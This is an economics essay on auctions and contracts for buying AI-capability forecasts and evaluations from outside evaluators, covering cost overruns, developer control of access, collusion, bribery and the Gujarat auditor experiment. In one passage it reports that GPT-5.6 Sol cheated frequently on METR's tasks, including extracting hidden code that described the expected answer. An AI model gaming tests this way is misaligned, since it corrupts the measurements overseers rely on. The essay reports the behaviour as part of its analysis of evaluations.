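Suppose B wins at a fee of $25,000, starts preparing its test and finds that the test will cost $200,000. The results would earn B $180,000 on average, so B does better to stop, report 0.2 and pay the fee. The regulator receives $25,000, the amount it expected to gain from the auction, but it has no forecast. That is a bad outcome if the regulator needs a forecast for reasons its value curve leaves out, such as a legal duty to take outside advice.

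B's choice depends on when it finds out. If it has already spent $70,000, finishing the test costs another $130,000, which is less than the $180,000 it expects to earn. B therefore completes the test and loses an average of $45,000 on the contract.

If B knows an overrun is possible, it can allow for that in its bid. Suppose it thinks the test is equally likely to cost $80,000 or $200,000, and it will learn which before spending anything. It would run the test only at the lower cost, for a gain of $100,000, so the contract is worth $50,000 to it before the fee, and it should bid that amount. This is more than it should bid if the test were certain to cost $140,000, because it can choose not to run the test at the higher cost. The regulator then has only an even chance of getting a forecast from B.

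The precision auction protects the buyer less. D won expecting to pay $100,000 per unit of precision, and the regulator based its contract on E's cost of $150,000. If D's work turns out to cost $200,000 a unit, D stops at a precision of 0.75, a standard error of 11.5 points. The regulator then pays about $107,000 on average for an estimate it can't use under its own guidelines.

Overruns like these are easy to imagine in AI evaluation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published costs, including these.

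| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 coding problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | About $40,000 |

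Evaluation costs vary widely with the model, the agent software and the limit on how much text the model may process. In one comparison, the most expensive agent set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks, so an evaluator that hasn't chosen a set-up may not know its costs to within a factor of ten.

Repeating the runs raises the cost further. The same article describes a benchmark on which an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed consistently over eight. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. If B had budgeted $8,600 to run each project once, running each one eight times would add about $60,000, the full amount of B's overrun.

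Human comparisons are expensive too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR hired programmers and timed them, and that one task took about eight hours. For RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine-learning research, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, for a maximum of 568 hours. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that would cost up to $56,800.

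METR usually reports an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A buyer worried about reliability might prefer the length it completes 99% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this would need many more tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long people take to do them. An evaluator that agreed to measure this could easily underestimate the work.

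### Costs that a developer controls

An evaluator's costs also depend on the companies whose models it tests. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them, which means free use of their models. Suppose B's $140,000 estimate assumes similar help, and a developer withdraws $30,000 worth of it before the auction. B's net research value falls to $10,000. A now wins with its bid of $25,000 and pays a fee of $10,000, so the regulator's expected gain falls from $25,000 to $10,000.

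The developer may care more about the change of evaluator than about the money. A's test can never raise the probability above 0.5, and a regulator limited to its three original options starts drafting rules only above 0.5. A developer that dislikes the rules could therefore keep any forecast from triggering them by withholding $30,000 of free usage.

A developer could also get A hired by helping it. If the developer gave A $20,000 in extra usage, A would bid $45,000, win, and pay B's bid of $40,000. The regulator would collect a higher fee than before, so it would see no sign in the price that the developer had influenced the result.

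Access can also change how informative a test is. Suppose B cannot test a version of the agent without safeguards, which makes a strong result less convincing. A strong result would have a one in four chance of occurring and would raise the probability to only 0.65, while a weak result would still lower it to 0.05. The test would then be worth $135,000 to the regulator, which is less than it costs, so B would have no reason to run it.

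Some developers do provide this kind of access. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its agent software (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Developers decide who gets access to their models and on what terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, accepts in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that versions with limited safety training may help outside assessors, but it leaves developers to choose when to involve assessors and how deeply. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that access usually comes through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers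 can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

A developer may have good reasons to refuse access, although a refusal affects the auction in the same way whether the developer is being careful or obstructive. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, lists risks such as theft of the model and accidental exposure of its details. These risks depend on how much access an evaluator has, which can range from sending prompts to inspecting the model's internal workings. The study finds that developers restrict access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack information they need.

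Control over publication can be as damaging as control over access. OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk if they depended on non-public information, although METR changed none of them because of OpenAI's review. Suppose a developer would let B report 0.05 but block a report of 0.8, leaving B to report the prior. B's test would then earn an average of 4/5 × $45,000 = $36,000, so B wouldn't run it.

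The regulator could reduce these problems by settling the terms of access before the auction, so that any winner would get the same models, free usage and right to report a probability. A developer's board can order this for its own models, and a regulator may have the legal power to require it, but an insurer or a funder would have to negotiate. Equal terms would stop a developer from favouring one bidder by name, but the developer could still offer a level of access that suits A's test better than B's.

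### Research that begins before the contract

Suppose B would spend $90,000 of its $140,000 on writing the projects and $50,000 on running them. If B has already written the projects for another customer, it still has to spend only the $50,000, so its net research value is $130,000. It bids that amount, wins, and pays A's bid of $25,000 as before. B keeps the whole saving, and its expected profit rises from $15,000 to $105,000.

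A newcomer able to run the same test from scratch would have a net research value of $40,000. Its bid would raise B's fee to $40,000 but couldn't win. If preparing a bid cost anything, the newcomer would stay out, and the regulator wouldn't get the extra $15,000.

Evaluators may also bid more than a single contract is worth to become the incumbent. Suppose the regulator plans two auctions a year apart, and two evaluators could each build and run B's test for $140,000. The winner of the first auction can reuse its projects in the second, where it will make $90,000 more than its rival could. Both should therefore bid $130,000 in the first auction, $40,000 for the contract and $90,000 for the future advantage. The regulator gets that money up front, but the bids no longer measure the value of the first forecast alone.

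Having existing tests is an advantage only while those tests can still measure new models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated", so METR had to design longer ones. Continually updating tests requires a permanent organisation, and in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) METR seeks around $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. A newcomer would have to match some of that spending before it could compete on the cost of one more test.

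Some evaluators lower their rivals' costs by sharing what they have built. METR's *Progress Report, March - June 2026* announces the free release of Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, which at least one government unit already uses. Published scores also lower costs, because an evaluator can use them to place a model on the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* without running any tests itself.

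Much of this potential saving is lost because evaluators publish only a final score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for overlapping evaluations of the same models. If they released their detailed results in a common format, the next group could spend its money on new evaluations.

Shared results create a different problem for the auction, because an evaluator can wait for someone else to do the research. Suppose another organisation will publish the results of a test identical to B's before the regulator's reporting deadline. A winner that knows this can skip its own test, read the published results and report 0.8 or 0.05. It expects to receive $180,000 without paying for any research.

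The regulator gets this money back if at least two bidders know about the coming publication, because each will bid $180,000. If only one bidder knows, that bidder pays B's bid of $40,000 and keeps $140,000. It may well be an established evaluator with contacts at the developers. Waiting can also make an evaluator's own research cheaper. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out that a new capability gets much cheaper to run soon after it first appears, while evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and on time could cost millions of dollars a year.

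An early deadline makes waiting less attractive. The regulator could also measure the evaluator's improvement against the public forecast on the day of the report. If that forecast is p, the payment becomes

$2,000,000 × [(x − p)² − (x − r)²] − F.

An evaluator that copies the public forecast now receives nothing before the fee. Honest reporting is still the best strategy, because the report r affects only the last squared term. But a neutral party has to set p, and the winner must not be able to influence it. Otherwise the winner could profit by first spreading a misleading forecast. B also faces a new risk in this version, because a rival could publish the same findings the day before B reports.

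### Bidders that know more than the prior

The regulator's value curve starts from a prior of 0.2. Suppose recent news means that all the evaluators now put the probability at 0.4, but the regulator hasn't updated its curve. Any winner could report 0.4 without doing research and expect to receive

$2,000,000 × (0.4 − 0.2)² = $80,000.

Competition returns this windfall to the regulator, so the outdated prior costs it nothing. Every evaluator raises its bid by $80,000, which raises the fee by the same amount. The tests are also worth more, because the event's probability is now closer to 50%. If the tests are as reliable as before, B bids about $225,000, A $157,000 and C $116,000, so B wins and pays $157,000.

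The result is worse if only one bidder has heard the news. Call this bidder N, and suppose it can't do any research. It bids $80,000, beats B's bid of $40,000, reports 0.4 and keeps an expected $40,000. The regulator collects a higher fee than B would have paid, and 0.4 is a better forecast than 0.2. But the regulator gets no new research, and B's test would have been especially valuable. B would have bid $225,000 if it had known what N knew.

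B can't solve this by bidding more cleverly, because the usual argument for bidding one's own value no longer works. It assumes that an evaluator's net research value, U, doesn't depend on its rivals' bids. This is reasonable if those bids reflect only the rivals' own costs, but N's bid also reflects what N knows about the event. If B learned that N was bidding $80,000 without planning any research, B could work out that N's probability was either 0.4 or 0, the only two probabilities at which the curve reaches $80,000. The contract would be worth at least $80,000 to B in both cases, so a high rival bid would raise B's valuation.

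Since the bids are sealed, B has to guess how its rivals turn their knowledge into bids. B no longer has a bid that is best whatever its rivals do, though there may still be an equilibrium in which each evaluator's bid is best given how the others bid.

Shared costs cause the same trouble, and winning can be a sign that the bidder has underestimated them. Suppose five evaluators can all run B's test, and it will cost any of them $140,000, mostly in charges for using the same models. None of them knows this figure. Each independently estimates it at $110,000, $140,000 or $170,000, with equal probability, and bids $70,000, $40,000 or $10,000 accordingly. The second-highest bid averages about $54,800, but the contract is worth only $40,000, so the winner loses about $14,800 on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their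 estimates suggest, but how much less depends on the number of rivals and how they bid.

A 2025 forecasting survey shows how quickly a shared prior can go out of date. The survey listed the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as 2%, but OpenAI's o3 model then scored 24%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after its release. Some participants had still reasoned from the old figure of 55% for another benchmark, on which o3 had scored 71.7%.

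Private knowledge is harder to deal with than information that is already public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about the capabilities of unreleased models and when METR will evaluate them. They use code names even with one another. These rules prevent leaks, but the researchers still know what they have seen. An evaluator with this access would start from a different prior than a rival that works only with public models, and it couldn't tell the regulator why.

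The regulator can at least collect a cheap public forecast just before the auction and redraw its curve around that forecast. The new curve will then account for news that most forecasters have heard, but probably not for what N knows, because N expects to make $40,000 by keeping quiet until the auction.

### Whether spending buys accuracy

The regulator pays for research because it expects research to improve the forecast, but studies of past AI forecasts offer only limited support for this. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts on subjects including AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports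 the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

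Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Under the regulator's payment formula, a report of 2.3% on the Olympiad question would have earned about $238,000 less than a report of 8.6%.

Expertise helped less on the tournament as a whole. Across the 38 questions with known answers, subject experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions, unlike most questions about AI benchmarks, concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

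In earlier contests organised by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, forecasters also underestimated progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins. The combined forecast on another platform, Metaculus, and Steinhardt's own predictions were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low. A buyer of AI forecasts should therefore be cautious about reputations that forecasters earned on other subjects.

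A later group of 421 people, most of them early in their careers, did better. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest survey began collecting their forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports these median forecasts and results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
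| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some participants had expected developers to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores. Further testing of models might not have corrected this mistake, because it was about the companies' behaviour.

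Forecasts of AI's wider effects were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Participants gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. A regulator that cares about these wider effects can't assume that an evaluator with a good record of forecasting benchmarks will forecast the effects equally well.

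The survey's good results came from combining hundreds of cheap forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, too, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters. In the auction, the regulator hires only one evaluator and loses this benefit, so $140,000 of research would have to make up for it. Neither the survey nor the tournament tested whether research can do this, because the organisers didn't pay participants to run experiments like B's.

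Statistical forecasts are cheap to produce, but they depend on the trend continuing. METR originally estimated that the time horizon of AI agents doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's 2026 update implied growth of about tenfold a year. A two-hour horizon would reach 6.6 hours after a year under the first trend and 20 hours under the second. METR had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points to go on.

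More analysis of the same data may not help much. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. Few records linked a system's capabilities to the resources used to build it, new versions of benchmarks weren't always comparable with old ones, and testing methods changed. Many of the results came from a few sources. If five evaluators each paid for an analysis of these records, all five could inherit the same errors.

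New tests can have limits too. METR had unusually good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
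| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. More runs might have narrowed the intervals, but they would not have shown which treatment was right.

Spending more on running an agent doesn't always improve its performance. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compares two set-ups on a test of web browsing. One cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while the other cost $171 and scored 42%. On older question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers found they could cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the possible reduction is only a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

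An evaluator that overrates its research can lose a lot of money. Suppose B reports 0.8 after a strong result, when the true probability is 0.5, and 0.05 after a weak result, when the true probability is 0.125. B's payments before the fee average zero, because each report moves twice as far from the prior as it should. B therefore loses an average of $165,000, the cost of the test plus the fee. If B had interpreted its results correctly, it would have valued the test at $45,000 and not run it.

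The regulator still keeps its $25,000, but it has acted on forecasts that were no better for its purposes than the prior. The auction also makes this mistake more likely, because an evaluator that overestimates the power of its test will bid more than an equally good rival with a realistic view, and so tends to win the contract.

In the precision auction, overconfidence can make the regulator believe an estimate is usable when it isn't. D expected its research to give a standard error of 8.2 points. Suppose D overlooked a separate uncertainty about the speed of AI progress in 2027, with a standard error of 8 points that testing can't reduce. The true standard error is then about 11.4 points, above the regulator's limit of 10. D spends $150,000 and receives about $67,000 on average. To meet the limit, D would have needed 2.8 units of testing instead of one, at a cost of about $278,000. If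 the overlooked uncertainty had been 10 points or more, no amount of testing would have met the limit.

### What each auction needs

The three auctions depend on these assumptions to different degrees. The data auction needs no shared prior because the regulator buys test runs, and checks their quality on delivery, rather than buying a forecast.

| Assumption | Value-curve auction (Braverman and Oshri) | Precision auction (Papakonstantinou and colleagues) | Data auction (Hu and colleagues) |
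|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators know their costs when they bid | Partly: they need to know the contract's average value to them, and a winner facing an overrun can stop and pay the fee | Yes: a winner with higher costs than it expected may fall short of the required precision | Yes: the auction fixes the price and the number of runs |
| No outsider controls those costs | Needed to hire the best evaluator, but not for honest bidding | Same | Same |
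| Research starts with the contract | Yes: otherwise the regulator may pay for old or published findings | No: finished work counts as a lower cost | No: existing runs are acceptable if they test the right system |
| Everyone shares the prior | Yes | No, but estimates must be unbiased | No |
| Spending buys accuracy | Not at any fixed rate, but evaluators must know what their tests might show | Yes: evaluators must know the cost of extra precision, and their cost curves must not cross | Yes: more runs must reduce the error at a predictable rate |

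## Few bidders, and evaluators with other paymasters

All three auctions also depend on several evaluators competing, and on the winner having no stake in its report beyond the buyer's payment. Neither condition is safe to assume in the current market for AI evaluation.

### How governments buy evaluations

In 2025 the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, announced a tender worth €9,080,000. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, five of its six lots cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software to test AI agents.

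Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors hold workshops on how each kind of harm could occur and which thresholds should cause concern. They also build evaluations that only the Commission can see, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and regularly brief the AI Office on new models and incidents.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. The other members are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp and SecureBio, which tests what AI models can do in biology. SecureBio (2026) lists three years of tasks, including adapting its existing Virology Capabilities Test, writing new tests and comparing models with human experts.

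British purchases have involved even less visible competition. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired SaferAI for £63,542.92 to review how the government's AI Security Institute assesses risk. DSIT did not advertise the contract, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons", and received one tender (DSIT, 2025). The notice weights price and quality equally, but this can't have mattered much with only one tender. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) records a larger direct award in May 2025, of £720,000 to the Canadian institute Mila, for delivering the *International AI Safety Report*.

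These notices describe payment for work delivered, and none mentions payment that depends on a forecast's accuracy. That is reasonable for a workshop or a set of tests, which the buyer can inspect on delivery. It is less reasonable for the thresholds for concern, because each amounts to a forecast that systems above it could do serious harm, and the contractor gets the same fee whether it sets the threshold well or badly.

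### Who pays for the rest

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their new models. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The remaining 166 or so average roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

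These outside evaluators are funded mostly by a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the funding is more concentrated than chance would explain. The mapping covers only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss others.

A buyer that counts the evaluators on a list may overestimate how many independent bidders it has. Two organisations with the same main funder may be reluctant to undercut each other, and if that funder prefers a particular answer, replacing one organisation with the other doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

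An evaluator may also work for both governments and AI companies. SecureBio has had a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as well as its European one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as one of the company's evaluators, alongside METR and the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio is therefore helping the Commission assess biological risks from AI while evaluating one of the companies whose models create them. Few groups have the necessary expertise, and a small one may need several customers to survive, so this isn't evidence of bias. But a regulator that hires such a group should know who else it works for.

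### An auction with two bidders, or one

Evaluator B won the regulator's value-curve auction with a bid of $40,000 and paid $25,000, which was A's bid. C bid $10,000.

| Who bids | Fee that B pays | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| B and C | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| B alone, with a reserve of $12,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 |
| B alone, with no reserve | $0 | $40,000 |

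B runs the same test in every case, so the regulator gets an equally good forecast. Competition affects only how much of the $40,000 gain the regulator keeps. If B is the only bidder, only the reserve price stops B from keeping the whole gain.

B can also create a thin market by paying A not to bid. If A agrees, B's fee falls by $15,000. A would have lost the auction anyway, so any payment leaves it better off. Bid-rigging is illegal in many countries, but B could pay A through a subcontract that looks like ordinary business, or return the favour in a later auction.

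The second-price format makes such a deal easy to keep. B still bids $40,000, so if A broke its promise and outbid B, A would pay $40,000 for a contract it values at $25,000. In a first-price auction, B could profit from the deal only by bidding low, perhaps just above C's $10,000. A could then secretly bid $11,000, win, and expect a profit of $14,000. A regulator that suspects collusion might therefore prefer a first-price auction, although evaluators would no longer have a simple reason to bid their true value.

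A reserve also limits what a deal can save. With a reserve of $20,000, B saves only $5,000 if A stays out, and with a reserve of $25,000, B saves nothing. But a regulator that has run few auctions has little evidence of what evaluators would pay, and could easily set the reserve too high.

Joint bids have a similar effect on the price, even when the partners have good reasons to work together. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia when no single auditor has all the necessary expertise. Six organisations won the European CBRN lot with a joint bid. They may well have complementary skills, in which case the Commission might not have received a good bid from any of them alone.

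In the regulator's auction, a joint bid from A and B would have no such benefit. A's test costs $35,000 and adds only about $14,400 to the value of B's, so the team would run only B's test. The only effect of bidding together would be to reduce the fee to $10,000. A buyer can ask the members of a consortium what work each will do and whether any of them could have bid alone.

The regulator can cheat too. After opening B's bid of $40,000, it could invent a rival bid of $39,000 and collect an extra $14,000. Evaluators that expected this would bid less than their real value, so a neutral party should open the bids.

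Attracting more bidders would help more than any of these precautions. A fourth evaluator with a net research value of $35,000 would raise the fee by $10,000, so the regulator could spend up to that much to attract it. A flat grant for preparing a bid would work, as long as the regulator checks that the applicant has a useful test. The regulator shouldn't give a prize to the runner-up, because that would encourage evaluators to bid more than their real value to come second.

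*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends other measures that would make it easier for newcomers to enter the market, including public tools, accreditation, clear guidelines and help arranging relationships between outside evaluators and AI companies. Help with these relationships may matter most, because a newcomer without access to the models has little to sell.

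### The price of a biased report

Suppose a developer wants B to report a lower forecast than B believes. Under the regulator's quadratic value curve, an evaluator loses an average of $2,000,000 × d² by reporting a forecast that differs from its belief by d.

| Change in the report | Average cost to the evaluator |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | $200 |
| 0.05 | $5,000 |
| 0.1 | $20,000 |
| 0.2 | $80,000 |
| 0.3 | $180,000 |

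A small bias costs little because the cost grows with the square of the change in the forecast. Suppose the developer offers B a bonus that shrinks by $4,000 for every percentage point in the forecast. B does best by reporting 10 points less than it believes, which raises its bonus by $40,000 and costs it $20,000. If the bonus shrinks by only $400 a point, B still does best by taking one point off its forecast, which raises its bonus by $400 and costs it $200.

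Under any smooth proper scoring rule, even a small outside payment produces some bias. The evaluator's expected pay is highest at the honest report and almost flat around it, so a small departure from honesty reduces that pay only slightly.

If B's report is off by 0.1, the regulator's decision is worth $20,000 less on average, but the regulator also pays B $20,000 less, so its own finances are no worse off.

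That protection covers only the losses included in the value curve. If rules for AI agents matter a hundred times as much to the public as the curve implies, the same bias costs the public $2 million, and the developer can still buy it for a little over $20,000. The regulator could multiply its payments by a hundred, but under a quadratic rule, raising the price of bias also raises the evaluator's possible losses and its reward for research. An evaluator that honestly reported 0.8 would then owe $120 million if the event didn't happen, and it would have a reason to spend far more on research.

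The shape of the curve matters as well as its scale. Suppose the regulator has only its three original options and starts drafting rules at probabilities above 0.5. An evaluator that believes the probability is 0.8 but reports just under 0.5 loses $180,000 under the smooth curve and $720,000 under the kinked curve that fits the regulator's actual options. At a belief of 0.55, the gap is proportionally larger, with the same report costing the evaluator about $5,000 under the smooth curve and $120,000 under the kinked one.

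Under the kinked curve, an evaluator expects to lose no money from a bias that leaves the decision unchanged, but a lot from one that changes it. A regulator worried about bribes should therefore pay by the curve that fits its real options, if other people don't rely on the exact probability. The two-prize contracts, designed to protect evaluators from large losses, have their kink at the prior instead, so they wouldn't deter an evaluator that believes 0.8 from reporting just under 0.5.

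Outside money can also decide who wins the auction. Suppose an organisation that does no research learns that a developer will pay it $70,000 to report 0.1. The false report costs it an average of $20,000, so the regulator's contract is worth $50,000 to it. The organisation outbids B, pays a fee of $40,000 and expects to keep $10,000. The developer spends $70,000 to replace B's test with an invented number, and the regulator collects $15,000 more than it would have from B.

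An honest evaluator can't match that bid without expecting to lose money. An auction won by the highest bidder therefore favours organisations with something to gain from the result, including those that want a *high* forecast. These organisations would have less influence if the regulator picked evaluators at random.

### Stakes that need no bribe

An evaluator can feel pressure even if nobody makes it an offer. Suppose B expects to earn $500,000 in profit from a developer over the next few years, and thinks that shading its report by 0.1 would reduce its chance of losing that work by 5 percentage points. The shading is worth $25,000 to B and costs it $20,000. B has this incentive even if the developer doesn't know about the report in advance.

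Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage accurate forecasts. An evaluator that hopes to sell forecasts for many years has a reason to be accurate if its customers track its accuracy. It may also prefer to stay close to other forecasters, because a mistake that everybody makes damages its reputation less than one it makes alone. If B believes the probability is 0.4 and every published forecast is near 0.2, reporting 0.3 would cost it $20,000.

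Many evaluators also care about policy. A nonprofit that wants rules for AI agents might spend $50,000 campaigning for them, and adding 0.1 to its forecast would cost it less. An evaluator that thinks the rules would do harm could likewise lower its forecast. Both might consider this honest, since forecasts usually involve judgement and a forecaster can settle every doubtful point in the direction it prefers.

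Personal ties are even harder to price. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent of Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

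METR's disclosure counts in its favour, and it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that has no equity in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. This definition barely covers ties to friends, former colleagues or future employers. Since talented evaluators often come from the small community that builds the models, a strict rule on social ties might exclude most of them.

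Boutilier's compensation rule, which deducts an evaluator's outside benefit from its payment, works only if the buyer knows the size of that benefit. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Disclosure would help a regulator acting as buyer identify financial benefits to deduct, but the regulator would still struggle to estimate the value of a friendship or a hoped-for job.

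The regulator could instead refuse bids from anyone with a serious conflict of interest, but this leaves fewer bidders. Excluding either A or B reduces the fee from $25,000 to $10,000. Excluding both leaves only C, whose research is worth just $10,000 after costs, a quarter as much as B's, and who faces no competition on price. A strict independence rule therefore needs a larger pool of evaluators to work well.

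### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on changing who pays an evaluator comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's pollution and reported it to the regulator, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

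Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all of them.

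The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once.

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

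The researchers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

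Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have done this. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor that cared only about immediate profit could have taken the higher pay and still skipped the measurements. But the experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

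The accuracy payment was also much cruder than a proper scoring rule. It depended on an auditor's rank among other auditors, and the ranking used the average difference between readings, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. But the payment was easy to understand, and no auditor could end up owing money to the pool.

A buyer of AI test results could copy most of this design. Suppose an evaluator sells the regulator 200 test runs at $50 each. Repeating a fifth of them at the same price would cost $2,000. The average of those 40 runs would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the regulator could detect gross falsification but not a bias of a few points. It would learn more by comparing results project by project and combining its checks across many contracts.

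Forecasts are harder to check this way. The Gujarat colleges could remeasure a chimney ten days later, but nobody in 2026 can measure the best AI agent of 2027. Repeating part of an evaluator's research could show that the evaluator did the work, but not that it drew the right conclusion.

Random assignment also lowers the net value of the research. If the regulator could pay each evaluator's exact costs and chose among A, B and C at random, that value would average $25,000, compared with $40,000 when B always wins. Random choice was valuable in Gujarat because it took the choice away from the plants. In the auction, the regulator already makes the choice, so adding a random draw would mainly hinder bidders with outside money. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms at work in the experiment's first year, and a random draw from only three evaluators is a much weaker safeguard.

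### Who should hire the evaluator

The debate over AI evaluators is mostly about audits and safety tests, but who chooses and pays the evaluators matters just as much for forecasts.

The simplest arrangement is for developers to hire their own evaluators. Illinois has adopted a version of this in SB 315, which requires large developers to retain an outside auditor each year to check that they comply with the law (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Under this arrangement, the companies that create the risk pay for the evaluation, and they can quickly give their evaluators confidential information.

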